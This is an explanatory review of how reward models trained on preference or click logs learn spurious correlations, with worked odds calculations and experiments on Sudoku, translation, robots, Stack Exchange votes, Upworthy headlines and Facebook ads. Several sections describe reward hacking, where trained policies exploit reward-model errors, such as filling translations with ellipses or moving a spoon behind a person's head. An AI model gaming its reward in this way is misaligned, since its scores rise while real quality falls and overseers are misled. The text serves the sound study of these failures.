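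Suppose $b=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$. The factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A phrase that the reference policy puts in 10% of its outputs has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Training raises the odds to 0.82, which means the phrase appears in 45% of outputs. The result is sensitive to $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Outputs with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
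| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

A bonus of 0.2 is small. In the Bradley-Terry model, a text with that bonus wins 55% of comparisons with otherwise equal texts. But if a reward model gave a phrase a bonus of even 0.08, the gap that Loghmani's Monday answers showed, that bonus would multiply the phrase's odds by 2.2 at $\beta=0.1$. Bonuses within a text add up, so their factors multiply. At the same $\beta$, three phrases worth 0.2 each multiply a text's odds by about 400.

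In the example of the thousand listings, a scorer that saw only the titles predicted a booking rate of 27.2% with the word "affordable" and 13.6% without it, so it gave the word a bonus of 0.136. Suppose the reference policy imitates the hosts and uses the word for 80% of cheap homes and 10% of expensive ones. With $\beta=0.1$, training raises these shares to 94% and 30%. The booking rate of cheap homes doesn't change, and that of expensive homes falls from 9.5% to 8.5%.

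### Why a good test score doesn't rule this out

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's UltraFeedback experiment, testing on held-out data from the same source barely revealed the reward model's reliance on spurious correlations. The held-out data contain the same correlations as the training data, so relying on these correlations improves the test score. The trained policy then writes texts in which the correlations no longer hold.

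Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in text generation in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They had a small model complete Sudoku grids, written out as sequences of numbers. They chose Sudoku because a program can check whether a grid is valid. They trained the reward model on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the last nine numbers contained a repeat, so the reward model could tell valid grids from invalid ones almost perfectly by checking only the last row.

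The reward model scored 99.9% on its test data. During the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote about 133,000 grids with no repeats in the last row, and 92.8% of them were invalid. The reward model gave these invalid grids an average score of 0.983 out of 1. In its training data, only about one in a thousand grids with no repeats in the last row was invalid.

Training can fill the output with texts that the reward model overrates, even without any strong correlation in the data, if those texts are rare enough. Suppose a reward model scores every text correctly except one in 10,000. Those texts are worth 1 point less than the others, but the model scores them 1 point higher. Its mean squared error is 0.0004, and it picks the wrong winner in about 2 of every 10,000 comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the bad texts by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000,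 so they make up 69% of the output.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives experimental support for testing a reward model on the policy's own texts. Reward models that were accurate on answers from the UltraFeedback dataset but not on the policy's own answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while real quality doesn't. It is therefore better to test a reward model on the initial policy's outputs than on texts from other sources. Such a test still needs correct labels, and it covers only what the policy writes before training changes it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, also concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good results from training.

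### Small reward errors and large regret

Regret is the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the trained one. The example with one bad text in 10,000 has a tiny reward error but a large regret, because reward error on test data weights each text by how often the reference policy writes it, while regret depends on what the trained policy writes.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse this mismatch for a two-layer neural network in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. Lowering $\beta$ optimizes the policy more strongly for reward but also magnifies errors in the learned score, so they derive a range of acceptable values instead of recommending the lowest. Their proofs assume normally distributed inputs and a true reward that depends on one hidden direction in the input. They also assume that label noise is independent of the input,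 so their analysis excludes confounding by something like a home's price, which would be an additional problem.

A guarantee is possible if the policy doesn't move too far from the reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a reward because it tracks what they want under familiar behaviour. They require the score and the true reward to have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the reference policy's outputs, but let them differ by any amount on outputs it never produces. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training on such a score leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy.

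They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a closely related one. For a policy that writes a single text per prompt, the bound of Liu and colleagues is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2}.$$

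Here $R$ is the true reward and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation under the reference policy. The score $\tilde r$ is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$ over the reference policy's outputs, minus 1, so it grows quickly if the policy makes rare texts common. The bound also requires overlap, meaning that the policy produces only texts the reference policy could have produced.

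The listing example meets these conditions. Across all pairs of home and title, the title-only score has a correlation of about 0.66 with the true booking rate. Training at $\beta=0.1$ still lowers the true rate from 19.75% to 19.2%. The bound allows this because it rules out only decreases of more than about 0.9 points.

All of the 0.66 correlation comes from differences between homes, but the policy chooses only the title. To judge whether a score is safe to optimise, a developer should therefore look at its correlation with the true reward among texts for the *same* prompt.

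Both groups turn their bounds into training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on $\chi^2$ instead of the usual KL. This gave better true reward in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in a test with a language model. Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the score and an assumed correlation. Someone still has to choose that correlation, because it can't be estimated from a log without prices, which doesn't contain the true reward.

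### Three ways a bad pattern gets a high score

Pang and colleagues distinguish three sources of bad patterns in a reward: systematic labelling errors, correlations that occur naturally in the data, and kinds of text that the data don't cover. The Sudoku grids with repeats imitate a natural correlation. Pang and colleagues also tested the other two sources on Sudoku.

**Labelling errors** can do damage even when they are very rare. The researchers labelled 500 invalid grids as valid in a set of one million, and made these the only grids that ended in 7. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on test data but accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning, fewer than 15% of the policy's grids were valid, and about 85% ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct solutions. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones,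 got 74.7% right. Imitation reproduces a rare error about as often as it occurs in the data, whereas reinforcement learning makes the error more common if the reward model accepts it.

**Missing coverage** means that the training data do not determine the score for some texts. When every training grid ended in 1, the reward model wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. The policy's average score rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. In a summarisation task, the reward model judged whether a summary was faithful to several articles. The shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). More than 90% of the trained policy's summaries had at most two tokens, and were arguably faithful because they contained almost no information.

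Natural correlations in real translation data also caused problems. Experts had marked errors in machine translations from Chinese to English, and a reward model learned from these marks to predict whether each token was free of error. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), and the translation policy learned to add them until more than three quarters of its translations contained one. Its reward rose, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 in any run.

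In another run, the policy began to use the word "conduct" often, which experts had marked as correct about 95% of the time. It wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. The experts' marks were accurate, like the booking records in the listing example. Ellipses and "conduct" were fine where human translators or earlier systems had used them, but the reward model learned to reward them anywhere. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such tokens would only lead the policy to use others that are harder to spot.

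They used small specialised models, and in the Sudoku experiments they usually set $\beta$ to get the highest score from the reward model, which makes exploitation more likely. They say they set out to show that the problem exists, not that it always occurs. None of their experiments includes an outside cause of success such as price. But the translation result occurred without artificial labels and with a KL penalty of 0.1.

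### Robots that score well and fail

Robot simulations allow a cleaner test, because researchers can write down the true reward, use it to label the comparisons and then measure how well the trained policy does. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) did this for three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons between recorded attempts.

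| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward, so the reinforcement learning had successfully optimised the learned reward. In the feeding task, nearly all recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for moving the spoon further in that direction, and the policy moved it towards the back of the person's head.

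More comparisons helped in some cases. Success at feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but success at scratching stayed below 2%. Tien and colleagues then varied the reward model's inputs and the reliability of its labels.

**Distractor features** are inputs that play no part in the true reward. In the reaching task, eight of the 13 numbers describing each moment were distractors, including the speed of the arm's joints. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it. Removing the distractors greatly improved performance in reaching but didn't help in feeding, where the reward model had learned the wrong rule for the spoon's position, which does matter.

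**Label noise** led to much worse policies even when test accuracy stayed high. In some runs, one simulated user chose the worse attempt a little under 3% of the time, and reward models trained on this user's choices did at least as well on the test data as models trained on perfect labels. In the feeding task, by a standard measure of distance between reward functions, the noisy model was closer to the true reward than the model trained on perfect labels on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that the policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

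**Partial observability** means that the input lacks something relevant, and it is the closest match to a log without prices. When the reward model's input included the food's position, the feeding policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without it, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without the food's position in its input, so the reward model needed that information to learn what to reward, even though the policy didn't need it to do the task.

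These numbers probably overstate the risk for language models. The robots learned from scratch and could reach states far from the data, such as very fast spinning. A language model starts from a competent reference policy, and training normally penalizes it for moving away from that policy. Comparing test accuracy with success is still useful, because a developer who looked only at accuracy would have approved all three reward models.

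### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two options says nothing about why the person made it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, works as follows:

1. A frozen language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, which defines a direction.
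2. A trainable network turns each recorded attempt into a list of the same length. The method splits this list into a part along the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it.
3. Training requires the part along the reason to explain the choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the two attempts to get equal scores from the remaining part.

The main test used simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, colour identified the larger cube. For example, it was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colours. On the picking task, an ordinary reward model got 54% of the swapped comparisons right, and one trained on both tasks got 60%. The stricter version of ReCouPLe got 82%, or 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

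In a test with four tasks, the advantage didn't hold for pulling the cube, where a simpler way of using the reasons did better, with 91% against 86%. Training on tasks with opposite colours also removes part of the correlation by itself, though the 60% figure suggests this was not enough.

The reasons were generated automatically and were always correct, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be noisy or expensive. They tested ReCouPLe only on simulated robot tasks, so it is unclear how well it would work for text. A guest who wrote "I booked because it was cheap" would supply the reason for the booking, which the log of titles lacks. But guests seldom explain a booking, and may not know how much the title influenced them.

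### What the KL penalty and early stopping can do

The exponential formula shows that the KL penalty weakens all parts of the reward alike, which is its main limit. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the share of outputs with the spurious phrase from 45% to 23%. It has the same effect on a phrase whose bonus of 0.2 is deserved, because the penalty does not depend on whether a bonus is deserved.

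The KL penalty is also better at preventing strange text than familiar text in the wrong place. Raising a phrase from 10% to 45% of outputs, with everything else unchanged, produces a KL divergence of 0.41. Picking the best of three samples from the reference policy produces about 0.43, by a formula that Gao and colleagues use. The divergence is far larger for a policy that often writes gibberish the reference policy would almost never write.

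Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the KL penalty is enough, treating the score as true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score by occasionally producing texts with huge errors. Its KL divergence from the reference policy can stay close to zero, and its true value need be no higher than the reference policy's. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough raises the true value to any desired level.

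The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with high scores, and calculated that writing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. A predicted booking rate can't go above 100%, so the worst case doesn't arise there either. But even with scores capped at 1, a bonus can multiply a phrase's odds by up to 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

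Spurious correlations can violate the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. In the listing example, the error is larger for titles with "affordable", and those titles also do worse for expensive homes. Optimisation can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre texts have noisy scores. The highest scores then go to mediocre texts with large positive errors, so strong optimisation brings the true value back to average.

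**Early stopping** means ending training before the policy has fully exploited the reward. Gao and colleagues provided the classic evidence for it in 2022. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the score from the model under training kept rising, while the score from the larger "gold" model that stood in for people rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

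$$d\,(a-c\log d),$$

where $a$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the reward model. This peaks at $d=e^{a/c-1}$. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the start. It only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

They could see the peak because they had the gold model. A developer with only a log has the reward model's score and held-out data from the same log, and neither shows that the true reward has started to fall. In the listing example there is no peak, because bookings fall as soon as the policy starts adding "affordable". If the reward also favors real improvements, such as clearer titles, stopping early may leave a net gain, but finding the right time to stop requires an independent measurement such as an A/B test.

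Tien and colleagues tried a KL penalty at four strengths on their robots, and none helped. They had to estimate the divergence with another trained network, and the policy seems to have exploited that network's errors too. This problem doesn't arise with language models, because developers can compute the exact probability of any text under the model.

Another remedy is to keep correcting the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to texts that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was. This clearly improved results in summarisation and chatbot training without new labels.

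In the listing example, such weights could remove the effect of price. Suppose the policy now uses "affordable" for every home. Hosts used it for 80% of cheap homes and 10% of expensive ones, so each cheap listing with the word gets a weight of 1.25 and each expensive one a weight of 10. The weighted booking rate is 17.5%, the true rate. But 50 listings then account for half of the total weight, and the calculation requires knowing how likely the hosts of each kind of home were to use the word. The method gets these probabilities from the language model that wrote the original texts. For titles written by hosts, somebody would have to estimate them, and a log without prices doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

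## Experiments on Stack Exchange answers and news headlines

The text-generation experiments described so far did not include an outside cause of success, such as a low price or a busy day. Loghmani looked for such causes in two real datasets, one of votes on forum answers and one of clicks on news headlines. The experiment on votes traced a spurious correlation from the data to the text that a language model wrote. The one on clicks compared reward models trained on a log with reward models trained on data from an experiment.

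### Votes as a source of preferences

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They gave each answer a score of $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. Each pair consisted of two answers to the same question with different scores. Answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they wouldn't form a pair unless exactly one was accepted. The rounding therefore excludes many pairs with similar vote counts, whose order a few more visitors could have reversed.

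The models first trained on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on Wikipedia edits, then on a much smaller set of comparisons for the target task. With 500 of these comparisons, the first stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters.

Some of what the model learned from the votes didn't carry over, however. Accuracy after 500 comparisons was about 5 points higher if the preparatory stage used separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of rankings, and Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on rankings had to unlearn them. In most cases, the stage also did more harm than good unless the model learned to imitate the better text at the same time. They hypothesized that a model trained on preferences alone picks up "trivial" features such as length and word frequency. They didn't test whether something outside the text had influenced the votes.

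### A greeting on every Monday answer

Loghmani trained the model on votes last, so no later training on comparisons could correct what it learned from them. The data came from Academia Stack Exchange, where answers posted on Mondays had higher scores on average. Questions posted on Mondays also had higher scores, which suggests that the site has more visitors at the start of the week and that their votes raise all the scores.

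A confounder has to affect both the text and the outcome. Monday traffic affects votes, but people probably don't write very differently on Mondays. To make the day affect the text too, Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer written on a Monday (4,937 of 33,194 answers, or 14.9%). Voters never saw the greeting, so it can't have affected their votes.

Loghmani first trained SmolLM2-Instruct, a small language model with 360 million parameters, to imitate forum answers to 5,000 questions (supervised fine-tuning). The model was then trained with DPO at $\beta=0.1$ on the 11,886 pairs described earlier. Each version of the model answered 3,000 new questions, and Loghmani counted how many answers contained each word of the greeting. The results for the two trained versions are averages over 25 runs.

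| Answers containing | "Happy" | "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.07% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

Most of the increase comes from imitation. A model that copies the forum should greet people about as often as the forum's answers do, and 13.7% is close to 14.9%. Only the change after DPO can reflect the votes, and in that step "Happy" rose by 7.5 percentage points and "Monday" by 2.7.

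An accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem. Of the 11,886 pairs, 1,845 had exactly one Monday answer, and that answer won 958 times. Always choosing the Monday answer in those pairs would get about 35 more right than tossing a coin, which adds 0.3 percentage points to accuracy over the whole set.

Loghmani also prints each version's answer to a student who wants professors to reply to every question in an email. Both trained versions begin with "Happy Monday!" The DPO version also uses bold text and links, which Loghmani suggests the model had learned to associate with good answers. On the forum, a link may be a sign that the writer did some research, but one link in this answer leads to a page for asking a new question. Several bullet points also repeat each other.

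### Whether the rise matches the odds formula

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty says how much a bonus should raise a phrase's frequency. Loghmani doesn't apply it to the greeting, so the calculation here is a separate check on the result. The Monday answers' 958 wins and 887 losses correspond to a bonus of $\ln(958/887)=0.077$. After supervised fine-tuning, "Happy" appeared in 13.7% of answers, so its odds were 0.159. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives

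$$0.159\times e^{0.077/0.1}=0.159\times 2.16=0.343,$$

or 25.5% of answers. The observed figure was 21.2%, which would correspond to a bonus of 0.053.

The prediction assumes that DPO attributes the whole Monday advantage to the greeting, that training reaches the policy that minimizes its loss, and that answers with and without the greeting are otherwise equally good. It also assumes that "Happy" appears only in the greeting, which is false. Only 9.1% of answers contained "Monday" after supervised fine-tuning, so at least 4.6% contained "Happy" without "Monday", and at least 9.4% did after DPO.

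"Monday" is probably the better marker, because there are few other reasons to mention the day in an answer about emailing a professor. The formula predicts a rise from 9.1% to 17.8% for "Monday", but the observed figure was 11.8%. It correctly predicts an increase for both words but overestimates the size of both. The fairly close match for "Happy" may be partly luck.

The Monday advantage in these pairs could be due to chance. This is more likely than the earlier comparison with a fair coin suggests, because a single popular answer can win several pairs. If it is chance, the pairs don't show that Monday traffic affects which answer wins, but the prediction stays the same. DPO fits the pairs it is given, so an accidental advantage can spread a phrase just as a real one can.

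A stronger test would add the greeting to a random seventh of the answers, whatever the day, and repeat the training. If "Monday" still became more common after DPO, the votes could not be the reason. A second test would measure the bonus directly by computing DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for the same answers with and without the greeting.

The experiment is good evidence that a meaningless phrase can spread even when the votes favour it only slightly. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary logs, because the weekday's effect on votes was natural but its effect on the wording was artificial.

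### Natural links between circumstances and wording

Nobody seems to have repeated the Monday experiment, but two papers from 2026 apply DPO to data in which circumstances and content are naturally linked. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used votes from Reddit, where each community has its own norms. For example, they describe AskAcademia as a place for formal advice requests and AskAnthropology as one for open discussion. They treat the community as a confounder, and their method inserts the names of several randomly drawn communities into each prompt and averages the DPO loss over them.

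Accuracy on held-out votes rose from 58.6% to 64.5% for two of the three models, and from 60.5% to 63.7% for the third. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, so the test set probably had 256 pairs, in which case the gains are 15, 15 and 8 pairs. It is also unclear what the method removes. Both answers in a pair come from the same community, so anything the community adds to all scores already cancels. The remaining difference is that communities prefer different styles. A model trained with random community names on every pair learns to ignore the names, which is not the same as learning what each community likes. Held-out votes from the same communities can't show whether the remaining preferences are spurious.

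*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that DPO amplifies a natural correlation, though its models recommend items rather than write text. The training pairs consisted of items users had chosen and items they hadn't. After DPO, the models recommended the most popular items more often and the least popular ones less often. Zhao and colleagues also argue formally that DPO will come to rely on a circumstance if it is more common among preferred outputs than among rejected ones, as the greeting is.

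Popularity is harder to classify as spurious than a greeting, because items can be popular for good reasons. The odds formula predicts that training will favour high-scoring items even if the scores are right, so a shift towards popular items doesn't prove that the model learned something false. Better evidence comes from experiments in which conditions changed between training and testing. In these, a version of DPO designed to rely less on circumstances did 17% better on average than ordinary DPO, which suggests that some of what ordinary DPO had learned was specific to the training conditions.

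### One headline from each test

Loghmani's second study used clicks, and no one had to plant anything in the text. The data came from Upworthy, a US media site that tested several "packages" of headline and image for each article on randomly assigned visitors. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, describe 32,487 such tests, which ran from January 24, 2013 to April 30, 2015. (Loghmani's paper refers at one point to the end of 2023, presumably a slip for 2013.)

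Loghmani kept the 17,682 tests in which only the headline varied, and paired headlines from the same test whose click-through rates differed significantly. To imitate logged data, Loghmani then kept one random headline from each test in the training set and discarded the others. A publisher's records look roughly like this if it runs each article under a single headline and never learns how another would have done.

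The reward models used Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia converted the article's opening, the posting date and the headline into a list of numbers, and Loghmani trained only a final layer on top.

| | Experimental data | Imitation log |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24,842 pairs, from 27,745 packages | 7,285 single packages |
| What the model predicts | Which headline won | The click-through rate |
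| Loss | Logistic | Squared error |
| AUC with Pythia-12B | 0.82 | 0.74 |

(The paper's text gives 8,499 packages for the imitation log, but only 7,285 fits its statement that this was about 26% of the total.)

AUC measures how well a model ranks headlines, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Loghmani computed it for both models on the same 8,387 held-out pairs from real A/B tests. The model trained on the imitation log scored 0.74, well above chance, so the log contained a good deal of information about which headlines work. The difference in AUC between models trained on the two kinds of data stayed about the same as the models grew.

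### How much of the gap is confounding

Confounding could explain some of the gap. Upworthy employees told Matias and colleagues that the audience could change a lot from one test to the next. If an article about a celebrity spread widely on social media, the celebrity's fans might make up most of that day's test subjects. Within a test, random assignment gives every headline the same mix of people. But the imitation log has only one headline per test, so a headline might look good because it reached an easily pleased audience.

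But the experimental data also included almost four times as many packages, and a smaller training set would probably lower the AUC even without confounding. The stable gap across model sizes doesn't show whether confounding caused it, because both confounding and a shortage of data could affect models of every size.

Pairing also removes noise. Suppose headlines for a popular story get click-through rates of 3.0% and 2.5%, and headlines for a dull one get 1.0% and 0.8% (invented numbers). Most of the variation comes from the stories. This makes the smaller effect of wording hard to detect for a model trained on one headline per story, even if wording and story are unrelated. The story becomes a confounder only if its appeal is linked to the wording, for instance because editors save certain phrases for their best stories.

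The imitation log was also easier to learn from than many real logs would be, because the model's input included the article's opening and the date. This let the model attribute some of the differences between stories and months to those inputs instead of the headline. A scorer given only the headline would probably have done worse.

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on Upworthy's clicks in several ways. They evaluated it on the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each Upworthy test run from October 2014 onwards. A model that learned which headline in a pair had won got 85.5% of these right. A regression on click-through rates got 82.7%, even though it first subtracted each article's average so that the headline got no credit for the article. Changing the loss to predict a rate instead of a winner therefore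 seems to lower accuracy by a few points by itself. These accuracies are for a different selection of pairs, so the difference between them can't be subtracted from Loghmani's gap. A direct answer would require training on pairs and on single headlines with the same number of packages and the same loss.

Loghmani also did not train a policy on either reward model, so the comparison only shows how well the models rank headlines that editors wrote. In other experiments, some policies trained on accurate reward models were bad, so it would be risky to infer from an AUC of 0.74, or even 0.82, how good a trained policy's headlines would be.

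### Giving each article its own appeal

Jung and An also tried a method that separates the article from the headline explicitly. They model the click-through rate of headline $j$ for article $i$ as

$$r_{ij}=\sigma\big(\alpha_i+\ell(h_{ij})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the language model's score for the headline and $\alpha_i$ is the appeal of the article. Training fits both to the recorded clicks. In the example with invented rates, $\alpha_i$ absorbs the difference between the popular story and the dull one. The score then has to explain only the gaps within each story, which are 0.19 and 0.23 in log-odds. The winning headline for the dull story therefore gets slightly more credit than the winner for the popular one, although its click-through rate is only a third as high.

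This method got 87.4% of the pairs right, about the same as the best alternative, which compares all the headlines for an article at once. But it needs at least two headlines per article. With only one, $\alpha_i$ can match the recorded rate exactly whatever the score is, so the rate gives no information about the score. For this reason, the method doesn't work on Loghmani's imitation log, or on any other log with one text per item, unless $\alpha_i$ is restricted.

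Without training on clicks, Qwen3-8B got only 53.7% of the pairs right when asked which headline it would click on. It tended to choose headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing lowers clicks. Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, got 72.1%. General knowledge about readers therefore helps, but so far it is a poor substitute for data on what they clicked.

Jung and An then moved from experiments to ordinary logs. At predicting likes on short videos, training on the log beat asking a model by 20 points. For news clicks, it only matched a model that was told the reader's history. For watch time, no text-only method did much better than chance. They acknowledge that these logs mix in the effects of the creator, the period and the recommendation system. Some of the 20 points could therefore come from recognising the kind of video that popular creators make. The results on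 headline pairs don't have this problem, because both headlines introduce the same article.

### Tests that were not quite random

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22% of the total, probably weren't properly randomised. These tests, which ran between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014, resemble a log more than an experiment.

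Matias (2024) gives the team's best guess at the cause. Upworthy's software chose a package at random for each visitor, but an outside service stored copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. The service apparently stored a page with one package and showed it to everybody until the copy expired, then did the same with another package. If so, each headline was shown during a different period, and perhaps to a different audience. Nobody could have found this fault in Upworthy's own code, but an outside researcher noticed that some packages had been shown much more often than others in the same test.

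The archive's creators advise leaving these tests out of causal research, and Jung and An did so. Loghmani started from all 32,487 tests and doesn't mention leaving any out, so some of the "experimental" pairs may compare headlines that different audiences saw. The effect is probably limited, because seven research teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without these tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

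### Choosing how strongly to restrain the weights

Loghmani's study also shows that a log can mislead developers when they choose a model's settings. The final layer multiplies each number from Pythia by a weight and adds up the results. To prevent overfitting, Loghmani added a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\sum_j w_j^2,$$

which keeps the weights $w_j$ small. A larger $\lambda$ makes the model less sensitive to every pattern in the data. Developers usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest loss on validation data, which they have held back from training.

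For Pythia-12B trained on the imitation log, validation loss was lowest at $\lambda=18{,}000$, but the model ranked the experimental pairs best at $\lambda=50{,}000$. At every model size, the penalty that ranked headlines best was stronger than the one that minimized validation loss. Larger models generally needed stronger penalties, and with a fixed penalty, ranking could get worse as the model grew.

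Loghmani's explanation is that the validation data contained the same spurious correlations as the training data. Click-through rates at Upworthy varied from month to month. If they were high in December, for example, a model could lower its validation loss by predicting more clicks for any headline that mentioned Christmas. Because the headlines for an article all ran in the same month, this wouldn't help the model choose between two of them, and might lead it to choose the wrong one.

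To check this, Loghmani measured the correlation between the model's average prediction for each month and that month's actual click-through rate in the training data. The correlation rose with moderate penalties and fell with stronger ones. The penalty that gave the best ranking was much stronger than the one at which the correlation dropped. Larger and smaller models showed the same pattern.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The date was part of the input, so the model could have used it to follow the monthly rates. Two headlines from the same test have nearly the same date, so ignoring the date would reduce the monthly correlation without necessarily improving the ranking. The best penalty can also differ between the two measures even without confounding. Halving the predicted differences between headlines preserves their order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the squared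 error can get much worse.

It is also unclear how much of the monthly variation a reward model should ignore. Loghmani points out that Upworthy's editors changed over time, and better editors may have written better headlines. In that case, some of the rise in a good month came from the wording, and removing all monthly differences would remove some of what the model should learn. Because this can't be determined from real data, Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM, a correction for confounders, on simulated headlines.

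A strong penalty is a crude remedy because it shrinks the weights on useful features as well as spurious ones. Loghmani needed the results of randomised tests to tell that 50,000 was better, and a developer with only the log would have chosen 18,000.

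## Deployed systems trained on user reactions

A company that trains a model on its own users' reactions can test the new model on a random group of them, which a developer with only a log can't do. Meta, OpenAI and the software company Cursor have all described this kind of training. Their live tests show whether people reacted better to the new model, but finding out why takes more evidence.

### Ad text on Facebook

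AdLlama, which Jiang and colleagues trained to rewrite advertisers' text, is the strongest evidence that logged outcomes can help. Its reward model learned from about 7 million of the same-ad pairs described earlier, which cancel anything the image or targeting adds to both click-through rates. People wrote all the texts, and each had at least 2,000 views.

The two texts may still have reached different audiences. According to Social Media Examiner, a trade publication, Facebook's algorithm chooses the best text for each user. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, warn that ads reach different mixes of users even in the platforms' own experiments, so comparing ads confounds the effect of their content with that of the targeting. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* calls this divergent delivery. Across 181,890 A/B tests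 on Meta's platform, the audiences were clearly unbalanced.

Suppose keen users click on 4% of ads and other users on 2%, whatever the text. If 70% of the people who see text A are keen, but only 30% of those who see text B are, the click-through rates are 3.4% for A and 2.6% for B. A reward model trained on this pair learns to treat A as better written. Even if A's wording attracted the keen users, it drew them away from B, so an advertiser who rewrote both texts in A's style would gain nothing.

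Chance also decides many pairs. If the true click rates are 3.0% and 3.3%, and each text has 2,000 views, the better text gets more clicks only about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, but even a perfect judge of ad text would score well below 100% on labels like these.

Training against this reward model reliably raised its score, but after a while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop, Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small number of human judgements. The second model can reveal errors caused by noise in the first model's data. It would probably share any error caused by divergent delivery, because the same system delivered all the ads.

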